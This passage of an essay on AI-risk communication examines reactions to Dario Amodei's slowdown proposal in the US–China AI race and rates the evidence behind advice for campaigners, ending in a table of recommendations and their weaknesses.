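Amodei had tried to address the China argument in advance. He agreed with Treasury Secretary Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, and he backed tighter controls on chips. Bessent has said of a Chinese lead that "Nothing else would matter", according to the New Indian Express. Two days after the essay appeared, President Trump still rejected calls to slow down. He said that America was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins", according to the Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*.

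If they mean this literally, the winner takes all, and that is the case in which a mutual pause is hardest to justify in Roussel and colleagues' model. Someone who disagrees with Trump could therefore ask what the runner-up would actually lose, without disputing the race frame.

Altman seems to have tried an appeal to status. In a joking paraphrase by the blogger Alberto, Altman replied to Trump that the president could win the Nobel Peace Prize. This is poor evidence of what Altman said, but the idea is sensible, because a leader who wants admiration can get it from a treaty as well as from a victory.

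Beijing's reaction shows the drawback of a message that promises to keep America's lead. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry saw Amodei's essay as more evidence that America wants "technological hegemony". The ministry treated a company executive's personal essay as though it were American policy. The state-backed newspaper Global Times carried criticism of the essay from three Chinese researchers. One of them, Xiang Ligang, said that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while trying to slow China down and widen America's lead. Another, Xiao Qian, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese models.

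These critics objected to Amodei's actual proposals, so gentler wording about safety wouldn't have satisfied them. Some American critics interpreted him the same way. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses him of agitating for an AI Cold War and notes that Amodei told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China".

The approach may not have failed. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI endorsed the essay within two days, and they might not have endorsed one that accepted a Chinese lead. Trump might have been more hostile to an essay that ignored China, and the Global Times might have attacked any proposal from an American company. The two governments agreed later that month to hold talks on AI, so the essay didn't make cooperation impossible.

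### When the listener isn't biased

People who warn about AI risk can be wrong to criticize worries about a Chinese lead as zero-sum thinking. Often the people who worry aren't thinking that way, and sometimes they are but the situation really is zero-sum. *Zero sum mindset and its discontents* (2021) says that people should use zero-sum thinking in zero-sum situations, but that purely zero-sum situations are rare and usually depend on a narrow definition. A tennis match, for example, is zero-sum if we count only who wins, but both players get exercise. Similarly, someone who says that only one country can be first to build a given AI system isn't mistaken, unless she treats being first as the only thing at stake.

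People who warn about AI risk shouldn't call a listener biased for fearing that China would use its lead to coerce America, or for doubting that inspectors could catch cheating. These are claims about the world, and they should be answered with evidence. Simply preferring to be ahead doesn't warrant the label either. It is fair for someone who thinks a Chinese cure for cancer must make Americans worse off but can't explain how.

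Communicators who want to correct other people's beliefs have to be accurate themselves. They can say that there is little sign of an all-out Chinese state project to build superintelligence, but not that China doesn't care who leads. They can also warn that an uncontrolled system might kill people in every country, without claiming that a race will certainly produce one. According to Soares, experts' estimates of the chance of destroying civilisation range from 2–20% to above 90%. No one can honestly promise that a slowdown will preserve the American lead if rivals don't slow down too.

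Campaigners have reason not to exaggerate, even when an exaggeration would persuade more people. If they tell an audience that China isn't racing, and those people then read about a Chinese company's plans for AGI, they may stop believing the warnings about catastrophe as well.

### Which advice has evidence behind it?

Most of the practical advice for people who warn about AI risk has thin support:

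| Recommendation | What it rests on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Start with an incident that has already happened, then explain what a more capable system could do. | AI evidence | The focus groups had no control group. |
| Explain how a particular policy makes the shared danger worse. | AI evidence | The one clear effect was small, dates from 2018 and may be a fluke. |
| Propose limits that bind both countries, and say how inspectors would check them. | AI evidence that unilateral limits worry people; argument about inspections | Nobody has tested whether details about inspections reassure anyone. |
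| Assume that the rival government will read the message. | AI evidence | It comes from the reaction to a single essay. |
| Say what the rival would gain from an agreement. | Evidence from other fields | The experiments were about shopping, and the effect may not last. |
| Correct exaggerated claims about how zero-sum the rival is. | Evidence from other fields | Nobody has tested such a correction on AI. |
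| Ask what coming second would cost. | Argument alone | Some listeners will sincerely answer "everything". |
| Offer a different picture, such as thin ice, instead of opening with a denial. | Argument alone | A listener may raise the race anyway. |
| Answer the listener's reasons instead of calling them a bias. | Argument alone | Some listeners really are mistaken about who gains. |

The first two recommendations suit almost any audience. Choosing between rejecting the race and promising to win it safely is harder, because a politician who cares mainly about beating China may not listen to anyone who rejects the race, while the promise confirms Beijing's suspicions. A campaigner who promises to win safely should say how much of its lead America would spend on safety and who would make sure it did. Without a figure, a developer can accept the message and keep racing. Amodei's suggestion of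 six months out of two years at least gives people a figure to hold a government or company to.
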